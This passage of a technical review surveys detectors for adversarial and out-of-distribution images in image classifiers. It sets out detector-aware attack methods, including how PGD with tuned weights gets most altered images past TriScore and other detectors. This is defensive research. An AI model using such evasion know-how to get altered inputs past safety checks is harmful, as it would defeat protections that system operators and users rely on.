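The last column comes closer to showing how well one detector could do both jobs, and most of its figures are high. But the results depended on the classifier. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning the detector on FGSM images instead of house numbers reduced the share of house numbers it caught from 91.9% to 41.9%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

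Lee and colleagues also ran one detector-aware test. They generated images by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a target class, using the second-to-last layer in one version and several layers in another. The images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the target class. The Mahalanobis detector separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs better than the other detectors did, and they concluded that it was robust to such attacks.

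That conclusion was too strong. The full detector perturbs each image slightly before measuring the distance, and Lee and colleagues found this step very useful for catching the generated images. But the loss they minimised used the distance for the unperturbed image, so the attack was optimised against a simpler score than the one the detector used. Song and colleagues' 2020 attack, which started from photographs, later fooled a Mahalanobis detector most of the time.

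### How TriScore combines three signals

TriScore, the detector by Gursoy and Mansard, attaches to a trained classifier and combines three signals that should fail for different reasons.

The first is the energy score, with one correction. Some classes tend to get larger logits than others whatever the image shows, so TriScore subtracts each class's average logit, μₖ, before computing the energy:

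E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp((zₖ − μₖ) / T)

The second signal estimates how close the image is to a decision boundary, where the classifier's answer would change. It starts from the lead Δ of the largest logit over the average of the next four. It then measures how steeply this lead changes with the features at a late layer, which is the length of the gradient g. The estimated distance to the boundary is Δ / ‖g‖, and the score is

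B(x) = −log(Δ² / ‖g‖²)

Suppose the lead is 6. If moving the features by one unit can reduce the lead by 2, they have to move about 3 units before it disappears. If one unit can reduce it by 6, a single unit is enough, and the image gets a higher suspicion score. Softmax confidence could be the same in both cases. TriScore averages the suspicion score over the image, its mirror image and a central crop that keeps 90% of the width and height.

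The third signal compares the classifier's probabilities for the original image with those for the mirror image and the crop. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and at most 0.69. The divergence is 0.003 if probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 change to 0.85 and 0.15, and 0.37 if the two probabilities swap. Feature squeezing works on the same principle, so TriScore includes a check typical of adversarial-example detectors as well as one typical of OOD detectors.

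To put the signals on one scale, TriScore expresses each as a number of standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. A plain average of the three would let two normal readings hide an abnormal one. TriScore therefore gives more weight to any signal that exceeds a limit, set at the 90th percentile of ordinary images for energy and at the 70th for the others. If rⱼ is the amount by which signal j exceeds its limit, its weight is

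wⱼ = exp(rⱼ / 0.6) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ / 0.6)

Suppose the limits are 1.3 for energy and 0.5 for the other two, and an image scores 0 on energy, 3 on the boundary signal and 0 on consistency. The boundary score exceeds its limit by 2.5, which gives that signal 97% of the weight. The final score is 2.91, whereas a plain average would be 1.

This protection works only while a signal exceeds its limit. If the attacker lowers the boundary signal to 0.5, the three weights become equal and the final score drops to 0.17. From there, lowering the energy to −2 would let the other two signals rise again. A stack with three thresholds would not let lower energy offset increases in the other signals.

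### Results when the attacker ignores the detector

Gursoy and Mansard tested TriScore on two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T), all trained on ImageNet. They ran ten attacks that targeted only the classifier on ordinary photographs, and compared TriScore with 15 other post-hoc detectors. TriScore had the highest average AUROC on every network, with 0.62 on ResNet-50, 0.72 on RegNet, 0.63 on ViT-B/16 and 0.66 on Swin-T. Every other detector fell below 0.60 on at least one network.

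TriScore ranked first among weak detectors but was still poor at stopping attacks. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it would have had to reject between 71% and 89% of ordinary ones, depending on the network. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each signal alone and the fused score caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Network | Energy | Boundary | Consistency | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
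| ResNet-50 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| RegNet | 16.9 | 12.9 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Swin-T | 7.8 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

On every network, one signal alone did at least slightly better than the fused score. But the best signal varied between networks, and a defender would not know in advance which one to choose. The signals caught partly different images. On ResNet-50, 8.9% of the attacked images were caught only by consistency, and each of the other two signals added more than 3%. The published overlaps imply that rejecting an image whenever any of the three signals crossed its own threshold would have caught about 22% of the attacked images. It would also have had a higher false-alarm rate, between 5% and 15%.

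Much of the benefit comes from combining dissimilar signals rather than from these particular three. Gursoy and Mansard also fused existing detectors. One trio combined softmax confidence, a score based on the spread of the probabilities, and the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. It reached an average AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.658 for TriScore. However, computing the distance makes the trio much slower and requires storing the features of 1.28 million training images.

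Combining several signals made TriScore more resistant to simple attacks, but on unaltered OOD images, seven of the 15 other detectors had a higher average AUROC than its 0.83.

### The detector-aware test of TriScore

Gursoy and Mansard then attacked TriScore with full knowledge of the classifier and the detector. They used 2,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs per network, a budget of ε = 4 and 40 steps of PGD. Each step combined a gradient that pushes the classifier away from the correct label with one that lowers TriScore's final score. Differentiating part of the boundary signal would have required second derivatives, so they treated that part as a constant.

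They rescaled both gradients to length 1 before adding them, so the weight λ alone set the balance between the two goals. The table gives the joint success rates (%) at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Any wrong label counted as a success.

| Network | λ = 0 (detector ignored) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
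| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |

At the best weight for each network, 86.5% to 99.3% of the images were misclassified and passed the detector. The three signals made attacks harder only for attackers who ignored them. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it.

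The attack fails when λ is too large. At λ = 4, its success rates are almost the same as the classifiers' error rates on the photographs before any attack, which were 24.4% for ResNet-50, 14.7% for RegNet, 20.0% for ViT-B/16 and 19.0% for Swin-T. The attack was probably no longer changing labels, and nearly all of its successes were photographs that the classifier had already mislabelled.

Conflicting gradients would produce this pattern, since with a large λ each step can lower the detector's score while undoing progress against the classifier.

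A designer who had tried only λ = 2 could have reported that a fully informed attacker succeeded on just 18% to 31% of images. An informed attacker can always ignore the detector by setting λ = 0, so a detector-aware attack that succeeds less often than that must be badly tuned. Comparing the two settings would expose the mistake on three of the networks. On Swin-T, though, λ = 2 does better than λ = 0, and the designer would need a wider search to find that the true rate is about 99%.

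Even the best results are lower bounds, because the attack ran once from each photograph, without restarts. On ViT-B/16, where the success rate was lowest, the attack fooled the classifier on 99.7% of the photographs that the classifier had originally labeled correctly, so when the attack failed, it was nearly always because the detector caught it. More steps or a weight between those tested might have gotten more images past the detector.

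The results for λ = 0 are hard to reconcile with the earlier benchmark, where the fused score caught only 6.8% of attacked images on Swin-T. At λ = 0, only 16.3% of images passed the detector with a wrong label. If the attack fooled the classifier about as often as the others did, the detector caught more than 80% of attacked images. Different attack settings may explain some of this difference. TriScore's performance against an attacker who ignores it seems to depend heavily on the details of the attack.

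The attack also started from in-distribution photographs and counted any wrong label as a success. An attacker who wants TriScore to accept a mailbox as a stop sign has to start from an image that the energy signal may already flag, and has to reach one particular class. The test does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

### Designs with more resistance

Other designers report better results under direct attack. The table covers two detectors whose designers gave the attacker full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. The attack budget was ε = 8, twice that of the TriScore test, and the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

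| Detector | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer inconsistency (Yun and colleagues) | PGD on a weighted sum | 77–79% joint success |
| The same, with an adversarially trained classifier | PGD on a weighted sum | 6–7% joint success |
| Separately trained verifier (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | Three attacks with 80 detector-aware steps | 51–58% of successful examples pass |

The layer-inconsistency detector combines two signals. For the first, Yun and colleagues train small networks on ordinary images only to reconstruct a classifier's earlier features from its last ones. They observed that an attack often changes the features sharply at just a few layers, and the reconstruction then fails at those layers. For the second, they apply a slight learned transformation to the image and treat the image as suspicious if the prediction changes a lot relative to the change in the features.

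Yun and colleagues convert both signals to a scale on which ordinary images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then add the squares. If the signals were independent, a threshold of 5.99 would give a 5% false-alarm rate. An image that scores 1.8 on both signals would get 6.48 and be rejected, while one that scores 1.8 on the first and 0 on the second would get 3.24 and be accepted. A detector that used only the first signal would reject both images, because its threshold at the same false-alarm rate would be about 1.64. But squaring also makes unusually low scores suspicious, so an attacker can't safely push a signal down as far as possible.

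For an attacker, fooling the classifier conflicts strongly with lowering the first signal. Across 1,000 successful PGD examples, the gradients for these two goals had a median cosine of −0.76, and the cosine was negative on 99.8% of the images. The gradients for the two detector signals conflicted much less with each other, with a median cosine of −0.05.

Bryniarski and colleagues designed their orthogonal attack for conflicts like this, but at this budget it succeeded on only 66% of images, compared with 77% to 79% for the simpler weighted sum. A detector that withstands one of these attacks may therefore still fail against the other.

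The weighted-sum result may itself be too low. Yun and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the attack worked best at 1, so a larger weight might have done better. The TriScore search, by contrast, covered weights on both sides of the best one. Rejecting more ordinary images reduced the attack's success rate, but even with half of them rejected, the attack still succeeded 25% to 31% of the time.

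Pairing the detector with an adversarially trained classifier reduced the attack's success rate to between 6% and 7%, by far the lowest in any of these tests. The two defences may complement each other, because the classifier forces the attacker to make changes that the detector can pick up. But the attack may also have failed because its goals were poorly balanced, as happened with the TriScore attack at λ = 4. Yun and colleagues leave stronger detector-aware attacks and restarts to future work. They also did not test altered OOD images in this setup, and Song and colleagues' experiments suggest that adversarial training could make those harder to detect.

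The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far gets its resistance from training. It begins as a copy of the classifier and then learns to recover the correct label from images that fool the classifier, challenge the verifier and have features typical of the wrong class. The original classifier still gives the answer, and the verifier only decides whether to accept it, which avoids the usual loss of accuracy from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the verifier alone was 86% accurate, compared with 93% for the classifier. Further tests showed that training on detector-aware attacks accounted for most of the improvement, while adding features of the wrong class to the training images mainly helped the verifier stay accurate on ordinary images.

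The pass rates of 51% to 58% cover only attacks that had reached their target class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept 1,000 of these per test. The joint success rate also counts failed attempts, so it can only be lower, although the difference is small if the classifier is easy to fool. Protection also varied by dataset. Examples made under a Euclidean limit nearly always passed on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers, but only 38% passed on STL-10. STL-10's photographs are larger, so the same limit probably allowed less change per pixel.

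USAD, the set-level detector by Zhou and colleagues, combines its measures of feature spread and response to noise, accounting for the correlation between them. They describe it as robust against a detector-aware attack. USAD tests whether a set of images comes from the same distribution as ordinary ones, so tampering, OOD images and harmless changes such as a new camera can all raise an alarm. It can therefore detect both adversarial and OOD images, but the alarm doesn't show which of these causes was responsible.

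With a threshold set on the original images, the layer-inconsistency detector also rejected too many ordinary images under severe but harmless shifts in the data. Resetting the threshold with images from the new source brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5% for all five shifts that Yun and colleagues tried. Until the threshold is reset, an adversarial-example detector of this kind acts partly as an unintended OOD detector.

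### Several detectors against the same image

A fused detector gives the attacker one score and so one gradient to follow, while stacked detectors have several scores, any of which can lead to the image being rejected. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one. One of the combinations consisted of three adversarial-example detectors that other researchers had designed independently. An attacker who knew about all three could still get images past them with small changes.

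In a newer test, Gursoy and Mansard took the images they had built to pass TriScore and submitted them to five other OOD detectors that the attack had not targeted. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, each detector accepted at least 99% of the images.

Gursoy and Mansard did not test a stack of all six detectors, but they ran the same images through each one, unlike in the Princeton experiments of 2019. Their figures therefore set a minimum for the share of images that would pass the whole stack with a wrong label. If each of the five detectors other than TriScore rejected at most 1% of the images, together they rejected at most 5%. On Swin-T, 99.3% of the images passed TriScore with a wrong label, so at least 94% passed all six detectors. On ViT-B/16, the minimum is about 81%.

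The six detectors are not very varied, since they all draw on the same network and four of the other five use only its logits. An image that gives one class a large logit, well above the rest, will tend to pass all four, as the altered mailbox passed both the confidence and the energy detector. The result is little evidence about how a detector would perform if it used a separate network or looked for traces of tampering in the pixels.

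The 2017 ensemble contained only adversarial-example detectors, and the six detectors in the TriScore test are all OOD detectors. Neither test measured how often an attack fools both detectors in a system with one dedicated detector of each kind. TriScore's consistency signal is the closest to an adversarial-example detector, but it shares a threshold with the other two signals and can't reject an image on its own.

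The difficulty of fooling a combined detector would depend on the starting image. An OOD detector should already accept an ordinary photograph, so an attacker who starts with one can use most of the permitted perturbation to change the label and evade the adversarial-example detector. An attacker who has to start with a particular out-of-distribution image, such as a logo or mailbox, must fool both detectors and reach the chosen class within the same small perturbation limit.

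## Re-tests of out-of-distribution detectors built to resist attack

An attacker who starts from an out-of-distribution (OOD) image, such as a logo or a mailbox, has to get past the OOD detector. A system with both kinds of detector would therefore be much safer if its OOD detector could withstand deliberate changes to the image. Since about 2020, researchers have trained or modified OOD detectors to do this and reported high scores under attack. Later tests with larger budgets or better-aimed attacks often lowered those scores, and some detectors that resisted one kind of attack failed almost completely against the opposite kind.

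### The two directions of attack

An evasion attack alters an OOD input until the detector accepts it, while a rejection attack alters an ordinary input until the detector rejects it. *HALO* illustrates both with a self-driving car that slows down when its detector reports unfamiliar conditions. An evasion attack could make dense fog look like normal driving conditions, so the car would keep its speed. A rejection attack could make a clear road look hazardous, so the car would slow down or change its route.

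Only evasion helps an attacker who wants the system to act on a false label for an OOD image. But many published results come from tests that attack both ordinary and OOD images, which gives much lower AUROC values. Suppose an ordinary image has a suspicion score of 0.30, an OOD image has 0.50, and an attack can move either score by 0.15. Evasion alone lowers the OOD image to 0.35, which is still above 0.30, so the pair still counts as correctly ranked in the AUROC. Rejection alone raises the ordinary image to 0.45, which is still below 0.50, so the ranking is also correct. With both attacks, the ordinary image scores 0.45 and the OOD image 0.35, so the ranking is wrong.

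But a detector in use has a fixed threshold. If it rejects scores above 0.40, an evasion attack that brings an input's score down to 0.35 succeeds, even though the AUROC is unchanged. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC under evasion and still have a high miss rate.

A defence can stop attacks on ordinary inputs but not attacks on outliers, or the reverse, because training protects only the regions it covers. *HALO* shows this with a classifier of points on a plane. Two squares contain the ordinary classes, two others contain outliers, and the attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 1.5. The squares are far enough apart that a classifier could resist every such shift. When training included attacks on ordinary points only, the classifier gave the right class everywhere the attacker could move those points, but some shifted outliers still passed as ordinary. Training with attacks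 on outliers only stopped those attacks, but some attacks on ordinary points still succeeded. Training with both kinds stopped every attack.

An out-of-distribution detector that resists rejection attacks keeps accepting ordinary images after small changes. It also accepts an altered image of a ship that the classifier now labels a truck, so in a layered system only the adversarial-example detector can catch it.

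### Re-tests from 2022 to 2024

Fort's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Powerful Near Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) examined detectors built on large pretrained networks. Pretraining had greatly improved the detection of OOD images that resemble the training data, but it had not made the detectors robust. Fort attacked the detectors' scores rather than the classifier's label. Small pixel changes were enough to make OOD images pass as ordinary and ordinary images pass as OOD, for example with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data.

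In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method Is Not Robust!*, published the same year, Azizmalayeri and colleagues re-tested detectors that had been trained to resist attack. They argued that the original evaluations had used budgets too small or attacks too weak. They ran PGD end to end on the detector's final score, for both ordinary and OOD images, with budgets up to ε = 8. Almost all the defences did worse than random guessing.

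*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz et al., 2024) tests whether 16 post-hoc detectors can detect images altered by attacks on the classifier. A detector that fails this test is a poor adversarial-example detector, but the test doesn't measure how well the detector withstands an attack on its own score.

### Training on attacked outliers

The defences that Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticised mostly build on Outlier Exposure and its training on OOD images. ALOE, the method of Chen and colleagues, attacks every training image before learning from it. For an ordinary image x with label y and an outlier x′, training minimises

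max L(x + δ, y) + λ · max L(x′ + δ′, uniform)

where each maximum runs over the changes δ or δ′ that the budget allows. The second loss compares the classifier's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. With ten classes, it is 2.30 when each class gets 0.10, and 4.15 when one class gets 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. The simulated attacker tries to make the outlier look like a confident case of some class, and training pushes the probabilities back towards equality.

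Chen and colleagues showed that even attacks with ε = 1 could severely weaken existing detectors. On CIFAR-10, the miss rate of Outlier Exposure rose by 95.5 percentage points. Their method, ALOE, raised the AUROC under attack by up to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on CIFAR-100, with almost no reported loss of classification accuracy. These results did not show how well ALOE would work against the larger attack budgets that other researchers soon used.

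ATOM, which was later fooled by generated faces, trains on outliers chosen from a large collection. It picks those that the current detector rates least likely to be outliers, attacks some of them, and trains the classifier to put them all in an extra class. It never attacks the ordinary images during training, which leaves it exposed to rejection attacks.

### Generating outliers near the training data

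Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, argue that the choice of outliers limits all of these methods. Suppose a detector uses a single feature that averages 0 for ordinary inputs and 4 for the OOD inputs it will face, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the training outliers also average 4, the best boundary is halfway, at 2, and an attacker who can shift the feature by 1 gets 16% of OOD inputs past the detector. If the training outliers average 6 instead, they are easier to tell apart from ordinary inputs, but the boundary moves to 3 and the same attack gets 50% of OOD inputs past.

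They therefore generate outliers close to the ordinary data, in four steps:

1. A language model finds words close to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw". Negative descriptions such as "broken screw" are added to the list, and words too similar to the class name are dropped.
2. An image generator starts from an ordinary training image with noise added, instead of from pure noise.
3. As it removes the noise, a model that matches images with text steers the picture towards one of the new descriptions.
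4. A filter discards results that still match the original class name too well.

The classifier then learns to put these pictures in an extra class, with PGD attacks on both ordinary and generated images.

Mirzaei and colleagues compared sources of outliers by keeping the rest of the method fixed and treating one class at a time as ordinary. On CIFAR-10, generated outliers barely raised the AUROC under attack, from 0.693 with ImageNet outliers to 0.702. The gains were much larger on handwritten digits, from 0.428 to 0.946, and on CT scans of heads, from 0.013 to 0.686. The generator therefore helps most when no existing dataset resembles the ordinary data. It also needs meaningful class names.

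The test on standard OOD detection used 1,000 PGD steps with ten random starts, aimed at the detector's score in both directions with ε = 8. On CIFAR-10, RODEO's AUROC fell from 0.932 to 0.695, practically tied with ATD, the replacement that Azizmalayeri and colleagues had proposed, which fell from 0.943 to 0.691. On CIFAR-100, RODEO clearly led ATD under attack, 0.647 to 0.548. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that RODEO still trails the best undefended methods on unaltered images. For example, a large pretrained transformer with a softmax-confidence detector scored 0.995 on CIFAR-10 before the attack and 0 after it.

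### Joint training in both directions

HALO trains for accuracy, robustness and OOD detection together. It builds on TRADES, an adversarial training method that penalises any difference between the classifier's predictions before and after an attack. For an ordinary image, the loss is

L(x, y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + γ · L(x + 2δ, ỹ)

and for an outlier it is

KL(f(x′), uniform) + β · KL(f(x′), f(x′ + δ′))

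Here f gives the list of class probabilities, and KL measures how far one such list is from another and is 0 when the lists are identical. The first term in each loss trains the model to respond correctly to the unaltered image, and the β term keeps that response stable under attack.

The γ term is meant to recover some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. It doubles the attack's change to the image, and its label ỹ is the class that an ordinarily trained classifier predicts for the attacked image. The classifier being trained therefore learns to resist changes within the budget while still responding to much larger ones.

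*HALO* also provides one of the fairer comparisons of these defences. Each defence used a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, and the attack was adapted to each type of detector and ran for 40 steps with ε = 8. The table shows the published AUROC values averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Defence | Training attacks | Unaltered | Evasion | Rejection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | None | 0.966 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
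| ATOM | Outliers only | 0.967 | 0.646 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| TRADES | Ordinary images only | 0.720 | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.461 |
| ALOE | Both | 0.765 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.359 |
| ATD | Both | 0.880 | 0.723 | 0.661 | 0.489 |
| HALO | Both | 0.911 | 0.796 | 0.778 | 0.618 |

ATOM's results fit the example with points on a plane. It was as good as Outlier Exposure on unaltered images and kept some resistance to evasion, but it almost always failed against rejection. TRADES fits the example less well. It uses no outliers, yet under every kind of attack it did slightly better than ALOE, which trains on attacks in both directions. ALOE did better on unaltered images.

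HALO led on every OOD collection except handwritten digits, where ATD scored at least 0.95 under every attack. Part of HALO's lead over ATD came from leaving out the extra images originally used to train ATD's feature extractor. When both methods got extra data, their average AUROCs under evasion were 0.801 for HALO and 0.798 for ATD. But ATD's average depended heavily on the digits, and HALO still led on three of the other five collections.

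The attack on HALO shows few signs of gradient masking. Increasing the attack from 40 to 120 steps lowered the average AUROC under evasion by only 0.0003, and an attack that used no gradients was less effective. However, the attack targeted a score closely related to the detector's rather than the exact score, so a better-matched loss might make it somewhat stronger.

Robustness also came with lower accuracy. HALO classified 84.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 80.6% for TRADES at about the same robustness. The ordinary classifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far protected with their verifier reached 93%, though in a different set-up. Under a strong attack aimed at changing the predicted label, HALO's accuracy fell to 47.6%. Since HALO is meant to accept slightly altered ordinary images, many of these errors could get through unless another detector caught them.

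The results also depended on the data. With road signs as the ordinary data and pictures of textures as the OOD data, HALO's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.983 under evasion. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, the AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.520, little better than guessing. Training on 25, 50 or 75 of the 100 classes changed the results only modestly, so the number of classes alone doesn't explain the drop.

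### Defences that flatten the loss

In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) try to do without outlier collections. They observe that adversarial training makes the loss change sharply when the network's parameters change slightly, which makes it hard to learn well-organised features. Each training step therefore moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. This favours parameters for which the loss stays low even if they change slightly.

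The network learns two arrangements of the features at once, one on a sphere and one in a curved space suited to hierarchies. It is trained on ordinary images altered by Jitter, an attack that adds noise to the attacker's loss. The detector scores an input by the distance from its features to those of its k-th nearest training image.

On CIFAR-10, the detector's reported AUROC fell only from 0.958 on unaltered images to 0.947 under PGD with ε = 8, and its miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate rose only from 22.5% to 28.7%. But the attacks may not have been working properly against the detector. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was higher under PGD (0.881) than without an attack (0.873), and on CIFAR-10, a stronger version of PGD did slightly less damage with 1,000 steps than with 100.

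Li and colleagues used standard attacks from a software library and describe none that targets the distance to the nearest neighbour. If the attacks aimed to change the classifier's label, the results show that they barely affect the detector. That is useful, but resisting an attack on the detector itself is much harder. They also report no classification accuracy, so the defence's effect on accuracy is unknown.

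The choice of training attack mattered enormously. With PGD in place of Jitter, the AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 tests dropped to 0.603.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Three of these studies tested some of the same defences. They used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, set ε = 8 and altered both ordinary and OOD images. The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack.

| Defence | *HALO* | Mirzaei and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
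|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.967 → 0.005 | 0.827 → 0.244 | 0.882 → 0.726 |
| ATD | 0.880 → 0.489 | 0.943 → 0.691 | 0.942 → 0.796 |
| ALOE | 0.765 → 0.359 | 0.978 → 0.050 | Not tested |

ATOM's score under attack ranges from almost zero to 0.726 across studies, and ALOE beat ATOM in one study but lost to it in another. The studies used different OOD collections, training budgets, numbers of steps and attack targets. For example, *HALO* retrained ALOE with attacks of ε = 8, which would explain both ALOE's lower score on unaltered images and its greater resistance.

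It is reasonable to compare detectors within one column, as long as the attack suits each equally well, but not between columns. The difference between RODEO's 0.695 and HALO's 0.618, for instance, would mostly reflect the different tests. None of the three studies reports how often an evasion attack also produced a label of the attacker's choice, so these figures can't be turned into joint success rates.

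### How ROSS scores noisy copies

All the defences above need special training. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a post-hoc method that works with an existing classifier and detector score, such as softmax confidence or energy. Higher scores here mean that an image looks more ordinary.

ROSS makes 25 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and computes the base score for every copy. It then takes the median score, m, and the median absolute deviation, σ, which is the median distance of the scores from m. For example, five copies of a ship might score 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, which gives a median of 0.90 and a σ of 0.01. Five copies of a mushroom might score 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, with the same median but a σ of 0.10. Stoica and colleagues expect the scores of OOD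 images to vary more under noise, because the classifier was not trained on images like them.

Stability alone is a poor guide, because some very unfamiliar images get low scores that hardly vary. ROSS therefore rewards stability only if the median exceeds a threshold s, set so that 95% of ordinary images in a held-out set exceed it. The final score is

S = min(m, s) + max(0, m − s) · (1 + λ / σ)

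with λ usually 0.05. If s is 0.60, the ship scores 0.60 + 0.30 × 6 = 2.40 and the mushroom 0.60 + 0.30 × 1.5 = 1.05. An image with a median of 0.40 keeps a score of 0.40 however stable it is.

Under this formula, the stability bonus never moves an image's score across s, because the final score exceeds s exactly when the median does. A detector that used s as its threshold would accept the same images with or without the bonus, and an attacker would only have to raise the median. The bonus can affect the miss rate only if the test uses a threshold other than s.

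The results on unaltered images mostly agree. With a score called GEN, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities, ROSS and the median alone had almost the same miss rates on CIFAR-100 (69.5% for both) and ImageNet (48.6% and 49.0%). On CIFAR-10, ROSS did better (45.8% against 53.8%), so the threshold there must have differed from s. Stability was also misleading on the two harder datasets. Used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.34 on CIFAR-100 and 0.38 on ImageNet, so ordinary images were usually less stable than OOD images.

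### How strongly the tests attacked ROSS

Stoica and colleagues designed ROSS to resist both evasion and rejection. They contrast it with ODIN, which slightly changes each image to raise its score, and PRO, which slightly changes each image to lower its score. Such a change gives some protection against attacks that push the score in the same direction, but it can weaken the detector against attacks that push the score in the opposite direction. On CIFAR-100 with ε = 4, adding PRO to fDBD, a detector that estimates the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, raised the AUROC under rejection from 0.329 to 0.388 but lowered it under evasion from 0.304 to 0.284.

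The next table shows the results of evasion attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over six OOD datasets. The last column gives the detector's miss rate when it accepts 95% of ordinary images.

| Detector | AUROC, ε = 2 | AUROC, ε = 4 | AUROC, ε = 8 | Miss rate, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.038 | 100.0% |
| Softmax confidence with ROSS | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.527 | 89.8% |
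| fDBD | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.179 | 99.6% |
| fDBD with PRO | 0.749 | 0.476 | 0.196 | 99.5% |
| fDBD with ROSS | 0.810 | 0.746 | 0.588 | 82.0% |

The claimed gain of up to 40 AUROC points, or 0.40 on the scale used here, matches the difference between PRO and ROSS at ε = 8. But the best version of ROSS in the table still accepted 82% of the altered OOD images.

The attack in these tests followed the gradient of the base score and did not account for the noise, the median or the stability bonus. It therefore targeted all of the plain softmax confidence detector but only one component of ROSS. PGD may find a point where the base score is very high but the scores of nearby points are not, and the noise then moves the copies away from that point. This makes the comparison with undefended detectors uneven, although PRO and ODIN were also attacked only through their base scores.

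Stoica and colleagues ran one attack through ROSS as a whole, with ε = 4, averaging gradients over five copies with random noise. It was weaker than the attack on the base score, with an AUROC about 0.03 higher and a miss rate about 7 percentage points lower. They argue that this is expected, because averaging helps only when the noise is much stronger, while the base score gives a more precise direction.

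Another explanation is that the attack was poorly tuned, since it did worse than the simpler attack. The TriScore attack was also poorly tuned at large weights. The median makes the attack harder too, because its gradient passes through only one of the noisy copies. An attacker could instead raise the average score of many fresh copies, much as Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients to break a randomised defence. Stoica and colleagues don't report how many noise draws their attack averaged, and they ran it only at ε = 4. The results at ε = 8 are therefore best read as showing how ROSS performs against an attacker who ignores the smoothing.

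ROSS leaves the classifier unchanged, so classification accuracy stays the same. The copies can run in parallel, so using 25 of them increased the time per image only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds on one graphics card. The main drawback is that ROSS detects unaltered OOD images less well, to a degree that depends on the amount of noise. The figures below are for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10.

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, evasion with ε = 8 |
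|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

The main experiments used a noise level of 0.1. More noise hides the attacker's changes but also hides the details that distinguish ordinary images from OOD ones, and at 0.25 the detector performs close to chance even without an attack. Other researchers have used median smoothing to prove limits on what an attacker can achieve, but the evidence for ROSS is only experimental.

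## What mathematical proofs establish

When an attack on a detector fails, a better attack may still succeed. A proof can rule this out because it covers every alteration within a stated limit, including those nobody has tried. Of the two kinds of proof that matter here, one relates detecting adversarial examples to classifying them correctly, and the other bounds how confident an attacker can make a classifier about an OOD input.

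### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if a system with a detector withstands attacks up to a distance ε, one can build from it a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands attacks up to ε/2. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems. It seems easier because a detector only has to reject an altered image, while a robust classifier has to label it correctly.

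A system withstands attacks on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either rejects that image or gives it the same label. Requiring a correct label for x rules out a detector that rejects everything.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2. The new classifier runs the system on the altered image and uses the system's label if the system accepts. If the system rejects, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the system accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of the altered image and the system accepts x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered image, and so within ε of x. The system accepts that image, so its label must be correct.

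With ε = 8, for example, the attacker might raise a pixel value from 100 to 104. The search covers values within 4 of the new value, from 100 to 108, which are all within 8 of the original. The same reasoning in coding theory shows that a code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

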